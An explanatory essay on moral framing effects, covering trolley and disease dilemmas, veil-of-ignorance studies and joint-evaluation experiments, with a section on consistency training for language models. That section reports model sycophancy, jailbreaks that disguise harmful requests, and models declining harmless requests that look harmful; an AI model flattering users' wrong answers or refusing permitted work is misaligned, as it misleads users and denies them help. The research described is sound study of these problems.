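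Having no verdict on which option is better is different from judging them equally good. If the certain programme and the gamble were equal, the certain programme would become better as soon as it saved 201 people instead of 200. Someone with no verdict can agree that saving 201 is better than saving 200 and still not know how either compares with the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues think that people's values are often this imprecise. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 but have no exact price at which she would be indifferent to buying it. Kahneman went further and doubted that people's answers always reflect an underlying preference that is independent of framing.

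Suspending judgment is too drastic when both framings produce the same verdict but with different strength. Andow warns about this case. Philosophers often keep the stronger of two conflicting intuitions, so a change in strength can determine which one they keep.

Suppose a person is 90% confident that turning the trolley is not wrong when she reads about "saving", and 60% confident when she reads about "killing". Her verdict is the same both times, so an experiment that only counted verdicts would record no framing effect. But if she thinks she needs to be at least 80% confident before doing something that kills someone, she will turn the trolley after reading about "saving" but not after reading about "killing".

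If she trusts the two framings equally, she could average her confidence under each and be 75% confident. She would then keep her verdict but not act on it. When the verdicts conflict, averaging moves her towards suspending judgment. If she were 80% confident under one description that the act is not wrong, and only 30% confident under the other, the average would be 55%, which barely supports a verdict.

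Averaging gives a precise answer, but that answer depends on which framings she has tried. Hearing two more versions that mention killing would pull the average down, even if they contained nothing new. She could avoid this by keeping the whole range, from 60% to 90% in the first example, and relying only on conclusions that hold throughout it. She could then conclude that the act is probably not wrong, but not that she is confident enough to do it.

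### Keeping only what every framing supports

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a formal rule of this kind in 2009. They wanted to work out what makes people better off when their choices depend on seemingly irrelevant features, such as the wording or order of the options. Under their rule, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the framing. We can adapt the rule to moral verdicts by asking which option the person judges someone ought to choose.

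Suppose an official compares three programmes for the disease problem. A is the original programme with a certain outcome, B is the gamble, and C saves only 100 people for certain. The official judges each pair under both wordings.

| Pair | Her verdict under "saved" | Her verdict under "die" | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | None |
| A or C | A | A | A is better |
| B or C | B | B | B is better |

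The ranking is incomplete exactly where the framings disagree. The rule still excludes C and prevents the ranking from being circular. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the official could never choose any of them when all three were available, since there would always be a better one. But she has to choose something, so the ranking can't be circular.

If one odd description led the official to prefer C to A, the rule would no longer rank A above C, even if every other framing supported that ranking. Considering more framings can therefore remove rankings but never add them. Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be excluded, such as those a person makes because she has misunderstood the facts. But the rule would rank A above B if the "die" wording were excluded, and B above A if the "saved" wording were. The official needs a reason to exclude one wording rather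 than the other, and the rule doesn't provide it.

The rule was also designed for a person's own welfare, where her choices have some authority. Her choices have less authority over what is right, and a verdict that every framing supports can still be mistaken.

### When a choice cannot wait

A person who suspends judgment about whether to turn the trolley must still either turn it or leave it alone. If she does nothing, she leaves five people to die, just as she would if she had judged it wrong to turn the trolley. She therefore needs some way of choosing without having settled which verdict is correct.

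One way is to hedge by looking for an option that is tolerable whichever verdict is correct. In the disease problem, an official might be able to use the certain programme for half of the people at risk and the gamble for the other half. This would save 100 people for certain and give a one-third chance of saving another 300, so the expected number of survivors is still 200. If the felt value of gains and losses grows with the square root of the number of lives, this split ranks second of the three options under both wordings. The official gives up her favourite option under each framing but avoids her least favourite.

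A trolley can't be partly turned, so hedging between two verdicts means comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. If one verdict is that turning it is wrong and the other is that turning it is permitted but not required, not turning it is acceptable either way. The comparison is harder if the second verdict is that turning it is required. Suppose the person deciding thinks that wrongly killing the man would be twice as bad as wrongly failing to save the five. She should then turn the trolley only if she is more than two-thirds confident that it is required. But that estimate may depend on whether she is thinking in terms of "killing" or "saving", in which case framing still affects her decision.

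The alternative is to pick one verdict provisionally and apply it to every similar case until there is a reason to change. This can prevent losses that come from following the framing each time. Kahneman and Tversky gave an example with two choices about money:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. McKenzie and colleagues accept that two choices that are harmless separately can together cause this kind of loss. They suggest that people often protect themselves by sticking to an arbitrary first choice in later,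 related decisions.

Picking a verdict does not make it more likely to be correct. If each of the official's two verdicts has an even chance of being right, and the same one is right in all of 100 similar outbreaks, she can expect 50 mistakes whether she sticks to one verdict or alternates between them. But sticking to one leads to either no mistakes or 100, while alternating guarantees 50. That favours hedging when the decisions are large and divisible, as with the two programmes. Picking makes more sense when the options are all-or-nothing and the choices interact, provided she records the verdict as a guess and doesn't later count her consistency as evidence for it.

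## Can one framing be singled out as neutral?

If one way of describing a case were neutral, a person could keep the verdict it produced and give up any verdict that conflicted with it. Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance, meaning that the judgment stays the same however the problem is described. One is to translate every version of a problem into a single standard form (a canonical framing) before judging it. The other is to count outcomes, as an actuary would, and ignore how they feel.

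### Translating every version into one form

Their model case is money. Business students traditionally learn to describe each option by the total wealth it would leave them with, rather than by what they would gain or lose. Suppose a woman with $10,000 faces two problems:

- She receives $1,000, then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing.
- She receives $2,000, then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

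In terms of total wealth, both problems offer $11,500 for certain or an even chance of $11,000 or $12,000. She may be tempted to take the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, as people do in the disease problem, but once she sees that the options are the same, she has only one choice to make.

A canonical framing can also expose a mistake. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices about money, 73% of people chose the sure gain and the gamble on losses, which was the worse combination. When the researchers added up the options and offered the two combinations as single gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. The combined framing shows which choice was mistaken here because everyone already agrees that more money is better than less.

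Even with money, Kahneman and Tversky thought the advice was easier to give than to follow. People naturally think in gains and losses unless they face ruin. A full translation also requires adding up the outcomes of every decision a person faces at the time, which people can't do intuitively even in simple cases.

Health and safety are harder still, because they have no obvious counterpart to total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should judge a health policy by all deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the disease in question. The answer can change the verdict. Suppose that 2 million people will die of other causes, and that the felt value of lives saved or lost grows with the square root of their number.

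| What the official counts | Certain programme | Gamble | Which feels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saved from this disease | 200 | One-third chance of 600, two-thirds chance of 0 | Certain programme |
| Deaths from this disease | 400 | One-third chance of 0, two-thirds chance of 600 | Gamble |
| Deaths from all causes | 2,000,400 | One-third chance of 2,000,000, two-thirds chance of 2,000,600 | Almost exactly equal |

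Counting deaths from this disease is the "die" wording again. An official who always used it would be consistent, but only because she had committed to the wording that favours the gamble. Counting deaths from all causes favours neither programme, but it makes 200 lives look negligible. Using any one framing every time guarantees consistency, so consistency is no reason to prefer one framing to another.

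### Counting outcomes

An actuarial count implies that neither programme in the disease problem is better, whatever the wording, so it supports neither of the conflicting preferences.

Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in comparing options by their average outcomes when human lives are at stake, but none when the choice is about money. Most people prefer a sure $800 to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average, and this caution can be sensible. The method also doesn't work for outcomes that have no objective measure.

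In the trolley cases, counting lives favours both pulling the lever and pushing the man. People who condemn pushing accept the numbers but think it matters how the man dies. Anyone who decides by the count alone is assuming that how he dies doesn't matter.

Another question is what to count. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people about a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients, aged 65 and 25, either of whom would live to 80 if saved. Counting lives produces a tie, while counting years of life favours the younger patient by 55 to 15.

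Kahneman and Tversky concluded that we can't expect people to make the same choices under every framing. They recommended framing a problem in more than one way to see whether a preference changes.

### Schelling's tax example

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman retells a classroom example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling told his students that the tax code reduced a family's tax by a fixed amount for each child, and asked whether the reduction should be larger for the rich. The students found this unacceptable. He then pointed out that the code treats a childless family as the standard case, but could just as well start from a family with two children and add a surcharge for families with fewer. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students rejected that as well.

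Some invented tax bills show the conflict:

| Family | Tax with no children | Tax with two children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Rich | $50,000 | $48,000 | $2,000 |

If the childless family is the baseline, the difference between its tax and a two-child family's is a reward for having children, and the students don't want the rich to receive more than the poor. If the two-child family is the baseline, the same difference is a penalty for not having children, and they want the rich to pay more than the poor. No tax code can satisfy both judgments, because the difference would have to be larger for rich families than for poor ones and also not larger.

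Kahneman concluded that people have no underlying preference for the framing to distort, either here or in the disease problem. He wrote that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, a supposedly neutral framing would only produce another verdict about a description.

The lecture notes *Framing Effects and Mikhail’s Linguistic Analogy* object that framing effects alone don't establish this. They cite a theory of order effects from the psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann, according to which one trolley case draws attention to part of the causal structure of another. A person whose verdict changes for this reason may be responding to a real feature of the case that she had overlooked.

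The tax example doesn't clearly support Kahneman either. The students favoured the poor both times, which suggests a stable preference about substance. They were mistaken in thinking that this preference determines how much a family's tax should fall when it has children. Suppose the rich family's bill rose to $54,000 without children and $49,000 with two, while the poor family's bills stayed the same. The rich would then get a $5,000 reduction for having two children and the poor only $2,000, but every rich family would pay more than before, so someone who cares about the poor would have no reason to object on the poor's behalf.

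Listing all four bills is therefore a useful canonical framing. It shows what each family would pay without using a baseline. The students would still have to decide which bills were fair, but they would no longer face two questions that seem to be about helping the poor but are really about the gap between small and large families.

### Whether there is a hidden preference to recover

People who search for a neutral framing often assume that everyone has consistent underlying preferences, which other framings distort. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and think that removing the effects of ignorance, inattention and weak will would reveal what the agent really wants.

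They object that removing these errors may not leave consistent preferences. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cafeteria displays the cake first, and fruit when it displays the fruit first. She may know all the relevant facts and reason correctly, but find each food more tempting when it is in front. Similarly, a person could understand everything about the trolley case, reason without error, and still find turning the trolley worse when she thinks of it as killing. A neutral framing would then have no hidden verdict to uncover.

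The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes that affect people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. Someone who drinks from a glass of poison because she thinks it is water has made a mistake, whatever her other preferences. But this reply only helps where a mistake can be identified, and in many framing effects nobody has found one.

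The objection is also weaker for moral verdicts than for preferences. A customer's liking for cake may depend on where the cake is, but turning the trolley could be wrong even if nobody had a settled opinion about it. A neutral framing could then be useful because it helps people see the reasons for and against an act, rather than because it reveals what they thought all along. We would still need grounds for believing that it helps. The lecture notes quote the philosopher Regina Rini's warning that people may wrongly believe they have set aside the accidental influences on their judgment.

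### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that people should choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in the society those principles would govern. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor can't choose principles to favour herself. The veil might provide a neutral view of a moral dilemma in the same way.

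Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance changes people's later moral judgments, in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one, people imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case, and said what they would want out of pure self-interest. Pushing the man would give them a five-in-six chance of living, and not pushing him a one-in-six chance. When they then judged the ordinary footbridge case, they were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise. The researchers found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in a question about self-driving cars.

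An experiment with 735 participants tested whether thinking about probabilities was enough to produce the shift. Participants considered a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group, the veil group, imagined having a nine-in-ten chance of being one of the pedestrians. A comparison group imagined the reverse odds, so that they would probably be the passenger. Afterwards, the veil group was more willing to accept a car that minimises deaths. Both groups thought about probabilities and imagined themselves in the scenario, so those activities alone can't explain the difference.

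#### Whether the veil removes bias

The best evidence that one framing can be singled out as neutral comes from the ventilator experiments, which had 414 and 1,276 participants. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, as you would expect from self-interest. When they imagined having an even chance of being either patient, their opposition reversed.

The veil of ignorance removes self-interest, but self-interest doesn't cause most conflicts across framings. People who read about the trolley problem have nothing to gain from condemning "killing" while approving of "saving". The choice behind the veil also has to be worded somehow. A five-in-six chance of living is the same as a one-in-six chance of dying, but people may respond differently to the two descriptions.

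The veil of ignorance doesn't help with the disease problem. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 600 people at risk has a one-in-three chance of surviving under the certain programme, because it saves 200 of them. She has the same chance under the gamble, which has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one.

#### Whether the veil builds in a concern for totals

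Someone with equal odds of being anyone in a survival dilemma will, out of self-interest, prefer the option that saves the most people, because her chance of living is *k*/*n* if *k* of *n* people survive. The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance of this kind to argue for maximising overall benefit. Pulling the lever and pushing the man both give a five-in-six chance of living, so the method treats the two acts alike. Anyone who thinks pushing is worse will object that the veil hides what makes it worse.

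A different dilemma can produce a different kind of answer. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-placed players or maximise the group's harvest by helping the best-placed. Participants who didn't yet know their own position were more likely to favour the worst-placed, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times as high in the first four studies as those of participants who knew.

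This is closer to what Rawls expected than to what Harsanyi expected. The footbridge case could hardly have shown it, because the worst-off person dies whatever happens, so concern for the worst-off gives little guidance. The veil therefore doesn't always lead people to maximise totals. In the tree game, the result may have depended on wording. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", while still showing bar charts of the outcomes, they found no significant effect, though with only 235 participants the study may have missed a real one.

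The veil of ignorance also has several versions. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Rawls's thick veil, which gives people no information about their chances of being in each position, from Harsanyi's thin veil, which gives them equal chances. In that study, the veil's effect on judgments about self-driving cars seemed to depend on the order in which people learned about their position.

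Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, want a veil of ignorance with even odds that don't trigger self-interest. As Bruno and colleagues describe the criticism, a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian gives people a selfish reason to protect the pedestrians. But those odds come from treating all ten people equally. An even chance of being the passenger or one of the nine pedestrians would give the passenger nine times the weight of each pedestrian, so choosing the odds is a moral choice about how much each person's interests count.

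The veil of ignorance is also a framing, since considering one case first changes the verdict on the next. Calling that change a correction requires an argument for impartiality. The argument is strong when a person stands to gain from her verdict, as in the ventilator case, but weak when the dispute is about whether killing is worse than letting die.

### Plain prompts in language models

Developers of language models also have to pick a framing when they train a model to answer different versions of a question consistently. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the most direct method. The developer chooses a reference prompt, *x*₀, which is typically a plain version of the question, and records the model's own answer, *y*. Training then makes that answer more likely for every other version, *x*, by minimising

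−Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Nothing in the formula requires the reference prompt to be the plain one. A developer could start from a prompt in which the user states an opinion, and the same procedure would teach the model to give the answer suited to that opinion even when nobody had expressed it.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues used the plain prompt as the reference. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, they added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Training made Google's small Gemma 3 4B model avoid the suggested answer 74% of the time, up from 62%. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 86% to 89%. Accuracy on the plain questions barely changed.

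They also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply with it. On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of these attacks fell from 68% to 3%. But on one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share the model answered also fell, from 98% to 73%. The researchers expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would make this drop smaller.

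Irpan and colleagues had good reasons to trust the plain prompts for both the multiple-choice questions and the jailbreaks. The questions had known answers, and the added opinion always favoured a wrong one. For the jailbreaks, they kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. People chose the plain prompts, designed the alterations and decided what counted as good behaviour. The method depends on the plain answer already being acceptable, and they warn that if it isn't, training could make a model consistently unsafe.

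Moral dilemmas rarely come with a correct answer to check against, and it is less obvious than in arithmetic which details a plain prompt should leave out. The answer a user prefers is irrelevant to a sum, but if she asks whether to report a colleague, her account of their friendship could be an attempt to sway the model or a reason that bears on what she should do.

### Affirmative and negative questions

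Even a one-sentence moral question may have no neutral wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 language models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. The proposal was worded in four ways. Two were "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", and the other two were more complicated and also mentioned his goal of saving his daughter. Each model answered each wording of each dilemma 30 times, which produced 26,880 responses.

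Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. On that measure, the three groups of models shifted in different ways:

| Models | Endorsed the act under "should" | Endorsed the act under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% |

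The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals under either wording. The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as approval, so the last row doesn't show that negation made these models favor robbery. Treating either wording as neutral would attribute to them a definite moral outlook that their answers don't support.

Disagreeing with both proposals can be coherent, since an act may be permitted without being required. But when people coded 198 of the responses by hand, only one took this view. They also found that 38% of the apparent endorsements they checked were not endorsements, often because the model's reasoning opposed the act. By their coding, endorsement fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not". The simple count, averaged over all 16 models, instead rises from about 28% to 42%. The hand-coded sample is small, but the size and even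 the direction of the overall shift clearly depend on how one scores the answers.

No fixed correction would translate answers from one polarity to the other. When the question used "should not", the US models' measured endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the US models' endorsement rose from 50% to 88%, while the Chinese models' fell from 48% to 25%. These models predate the strongest ones now available, and they had to give a decision before any reasoning, so the figures describe immediate answers. Reasoning models may do better, since Grok 4.1's answers shifted less than half as much across the four wordings with reasoning as without it.

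The affirmative wording is the stronger candidate for a neutral framing. It is simpler, and pairs of models agreed 73% of the time under "should", compared with 59% under "should not". But the models might agree because of shared training rather than better judgment, and asking whether a man should rob a store already singles out robbery as the option to consider. Elkins and Chun suggest asking the question both ways and flagging any mismatch for a person to review, though they haven't tested whether this helps. The two wordings could also be presented together, but a side-by-side comparison is itself a framing. A question that offers "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" as answers would let a model call the robbery permitted but not required, but it is a framing too, and one of the answers would still have to come first.

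## Which judgment do people give up when they compare cases side by side?

If no single description is neutral, a person could look at both versions together and see which verdict she still wants to keep. Psychologists call this joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, people judge each case without seeing the other.

Judging options one at a time and judging them side by side can produce opposite preferences, even when the wording stays the same. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) gives the example of two job offers. The first pays the applicant $75,000, the same as others with similar credentials. The second pays her $85,000 but pays the others $95,000. People who see one offer at a time tend to rate the equal one more highly, but people who see both tend to prefer the one that pays them more.

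The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues reviewed many such reversals in 1999. Hsee explains them by noting that some features are hard to judge in isolation. An applicant may not know whether $85,000 is a good salary, but she can easily see that earning less than her colleagues is unfair. Comparing it with the $75,000 offer makes the higher salary easy to judge too.

Joint evaluation can improve judgments. In a hiring study by Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman, employers who considered candidates separately preferred men for maths tasks and women for verbal tasks, while those who compared candidates chose on performance.

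The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that neither judging cases separately nor judging them side by side is always better. People who judge cases separately can overlook a feature because they have nothing to compare it with, while people who judge them side by side can give a difference too much weight because the comparison makes it stand out. For example, an applicant who takes an $85,000 job over another offer won't spend her days comparing the two, but she will work alongside people who earn $10,000 more than she does.

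### Moral consistency reasoning

Campbell and Kumar, the philosophers who developed the notion of practical inconsistency, propose a model of moral reasoning based on comparing cases. They call it moral consistency reasoning and intend it to describe both how people resolve moral conflicts and how they should. In the model, people have an intuitive system that responds quickly and emotionally and a slower system that reasons.

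Paulo divides the process into five steps. We can apply them to the Norwegian mother who wanted to surrender Jan Baalsrud to the Nazis until her son Marius asked her to imagine him in Jan's position:

1. She responds to each case. Surrendering Jan seems necessary, but surrendering Marius seems repugnant.
2. She notices that the cases are similar and her responses are not, so she looks for a difference that would justify this. Marius is her son and Jan is a stranger, for example. She consults her intuitions about whether that matters.
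3. If it doesn't seem to matter, the inconsistency makes her uncomfortable and she wants to resolve it.
4. She either revises the "less tenable" response or looks for another difference between the cases.
5. If she thinks of another difference, she imagines new cases to test it and starts again.

The mother saw no relevant difference, so she stopped at the fourth step and gave up her verdict on Jan.

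Paulo illustrates the fifth step with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins their clothes, but many think they may buy luxuries rather than feed a starving child abroad. Someone might reply that only one person can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer therefore adds bystanders at the pond who do nothing. If the duty to save the child remains, the presence of other possible helpers can't be the moral difference between the two cases.

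### What makes a response "less tenable"

The instruction to revise the less tenable response helps only if a person can tell which response that is. One possible criterion is certainty. In Paulo's account, the mother gave up her verdict on Jan because she was much more certain about Marius. It works well for Singer's example, because hardly anyone could be persuaded to let the child in the pond drown.

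It works less well for the mother. She was certain about Marius at least partly because she loved him. Her love may have helped her see what Jan's life was worth, or it may have made her forget the danger to her family and neighbours. She can't tell which from the strength of her response.

Her certainty also depended on the comparison Marius chose. He could have asked instead whether her sister's family should surrender a stranger if the Nazis were about to murder them all for hiding him. She might have been just as certain that they should, and her first verdict on Jan would then have seemed the easier one to defend.

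Campbell acknowledges that the mother could have answered Marius just as consistently by saying that, much as she loved him, a family in Oslo would have to surrender him too. Paulo adds that surrendering Jan may have been wrong if we treat the case as one of helping people in danger, but right if we treat it as one of protecting one's family.

A better criterion is whether a response rests on a factual mistake. Rehren and Blunden report that Kumar and Campbell argue in later work that consistency reasoning leads to moral progress when people also have accurate beliefs about the world. For example, someone may think it fair to exclude women from senior jobs because he believes they can't do them well. When he learns that they can, he loses his reason for treating them differently from men, so his verdict on women is the one to revise. But this criterion doesn't help with the "killing" and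 "saving" descriptions of the trolley case, where verdicts conflict without any factual mistake.

Without a criterion such as certainty or factual accuracy, "less tenable" only means whichever response a person gives up. She can use the model to check whether her cases really differ, which can resolve some conflicts. If she finds no difference, she still needs a reason to prefer one response.

There is also little direct evidence that people reason in this way. Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about order effects, but Rehren and Blunden point out that these papers did not investigate consistency reasoning and that their results have other plausible explanations. Experiments in which people compare cases side by side are more informative.

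### Two runaway boxcars at once

In their first experiment, Barak-Corren and Bazerman randomly divided 300 people into three groups. One group read a version of the switch case, in which flipping a switch would divert an empty boxcar from three workmen towards one. Another read a version of the footbridge case, in which flipping a switch would open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of the boxcar. He would die, but his body would slow the boxcar enough for five workmen to escape. The third group imagined standing between two sets of tracks with both emergencies happening at once. They had time to flip only one switch, and could also choose to flip neither.

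Each choice in the joint version fits a different moral principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives. Diverting the boxcar fits the doctrine of double effect, which permits causing a death as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. Doing nothing fits a rule against all harmful action. Dropping the man and diverting the boxcar both involve a switch, so physical contact with the victim can't explain why people treat them differently.

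A second experiment repeated the first with new participants. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 201 participants had said what they would do and 309 had said what they should do.

| | Experiment 1 ("would") | Experiment 2 ("would") | Experiment 2 ("should") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging separately** | | | |
| Divert rather than do nothing | 75.5% | 87.5% | 73% |
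| Drop rather than do nothing | 41% | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| **Judging jointly** | | | |
| Drop | 45% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Divert | 18.1% | 23% | 19% |
| Neither | 37.2% | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Diverting was the more popular act when people judged the cases separately, at 75.5%, but the least popular choice when they judged them jointly, at 18.1%. Much of this drop comes from the design of the experiment. People in the joint group could flip only one switch, so those who approved of both acts had to choose between them, and dropping the man saved more people.

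We can estimate how many people would have chosen each option if the comparison had changed nobody's mind. Suppose that everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the boxcar, and picks the switch that saves more lives. In the first experiment, 41% would then drop the man, 24.5% would do nothing, and 34.5% would divert the boxcar. In fact 18.1% diverted it, about half the expected share. The share was also about half in the second experiment, where 23% diverted it instead of 46% for "would", and 19% instead of 35% for "should".

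Comparing the cases seems to have made the middle position, that diverting is acceptable and dropping is not, less attractive. In the first experiment, doing nothing gained about 13 percentage points over its expected share, and dropping gained 4. In the second, nearly all of the gain went to doing nothing when participants were asked what they would do, but the two options gained about equally when participants were asked what they should do. These are net changes between groups. Nobody judged the cases both separately and jointly, so the experiments can't show how any individual revised her verdicts.

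Barak-Corren and Bazerman conclude that comparing the cases may split people into two camps, one that always accepts killing to save more lives and one that never does. If the two cases deserve the same verdict, at least one camp is now wrong about both.

#### What people chose when they had to act

Some participants may have chosen to do nothing because the decision was unpleasant, rather than because they believed all harmful action is wrong. To learn more about them, the researchers told everyone in the joint groups of the second experiment to assume their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. The other five repeated their first choice or gave no answer.

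When first and second choices were combined and doing nothing was excluded, about 65% of people preferred dropping to diverting. Barak-Corren and Bazerman see this as a shift towards saving the most lives. The result doesn't show that the 37 had stopped believing in a rule against harm, because someone can think both acts are wrong and still think that, if she must do one, she should save five people rather than three.

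A third experiment, with 330 participants, asked how moral each act was. People who judged the acts separately used a scale from 1 to 10, and their average ratings were 6.0 for diverting and 5.0 for dropping. People who judged them jointly used a scale from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better), and their average was −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.02). The preference reversed, but the joint group favoured dropping only slightly.

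Even this reversal need not be a framing effect, because the joint version changes the facts. When the boxcar heading for three workmen is the only emergency, diverting it kills one person and nobody else dies. In the joint version, diverting it also means leaving five people to die on the other track, so six people die, compared with four if the man is dropped. A person could consistently think that diverting is better than dropping when each is the only emergency, and that dropping is better when she has to choose which group to save.

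#### Whether the middle position was a mistake

The experiments would show people correcting an error only if diverting and dropping deserved the same verdict, and many philosophers deny that they do. Diverting the boxcar kills the man on the side track because he is in the way, and the rescue would work just as well if he weren't there. Dropping the man through the trapdoor kills him because the rescue uses his body to slow the boxcar. If that difference matters, it was correct to accept diverting and reject dropping, and the comparison led some people to give up a correct verdict.

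Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people give up the middle position because they can't explain it. In earlier research by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, most people couldn't justify their different verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases, and only a small minority clearly appealed to the doctrine of double effect. The principles "save the most lives" and "do no harm" are much easier to put into words.

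A principle can be correct even if few people can state it on demand. Native speakers, for example, can correctly recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to name the rule. If comparing cases favours verdicts that are easy to defend in words, it will help people give up prejudices they can't justify, as in the hiring experiment, but it will also lead them to give up sound verdicts they can't explain.

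Changing one option in a side-by-side comparison can also change how people judge the others. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe a 2011 experiment in which Shallow and his colleagues asked people to rate pushing the man, diverting the trolley and doing nothing, all side by side. Pushing led to one death and doing nothing to five. When diverting led to four deaths, close to the result of doing nothing, people rated doing nothing lower. When diverting led to two, close to the result of pushing, they rated pushing lower.

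### Reconsidering equivalent cases

The 2026 study *Fallible but improvable* is a better test of how people handle framing conflicts, because it used pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent and had the same people judge each pair twice. The 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) credits the study to Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi.

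Participants in the main experiment first rated all the cases one at a time, then rated them again in one of three ways. One group saw the cases on separate screens as before, and another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. The third group also saw both cases on one screen, but first looked at their earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent.

In the second round, participants made 46% of the pairs that had started out inconsistent (62% of the total) fully consistent. They narrowed the gap in another 17%, left it unchanged in 30% and widened it in 7%. The results for the three groups were:

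| Pairs that were inconsistent at first | Separate screens | One screen | One screen with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Gap narrowed but remained | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Gap stayed the same | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Gap widened | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The researchers also gave each person an inconsistency score by adding up the gaps between her ratings within each of the five pairs. Each gap could range from 0 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. The score averaged about 5 in the first round in every group. It then fell by an average of 23% for people who saw the cases separately again, 38% for those who saw them together and 48% for those who also received the prompt.

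The difference between 23% and 38% is good evidence that seeing equivalent cases together makes people more consistent, though the effect is small (Cohen's d = 0.27). The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the prompt didn't increase the share of pairs that became fully consistent.

Some of the pairs that became consistent on separate screens probably did so by chance, since ratings fluctuate even when the framing stays the same. This happens in all three groups, so it can't easily explain why the single screen produced more consistency. But people who see two similar cases together may guess that the researchers want the same answer to both, and they can match their ratings without any moral thought.

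Noticing a conflict also mattered less than we might expect from the model of moral consistency reasoning. People who admitted that their ratings were inconsistent were more likely to reduce the gap, but some admitted it and changed nothing, and others became more consistent without admitting it.

Other people may be able to help us notice inconsistencies in our moral judgments. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 814 and 1,623 participants, chosen to represent the UK population. In both, people recognised inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgments than in their own. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see this as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views.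 Marius did this for his mother when he pointed out a comparison she had missed, but his choice of comparison shows that a helper can also influence which verdict someone keeps.

### Whether people become more accurate

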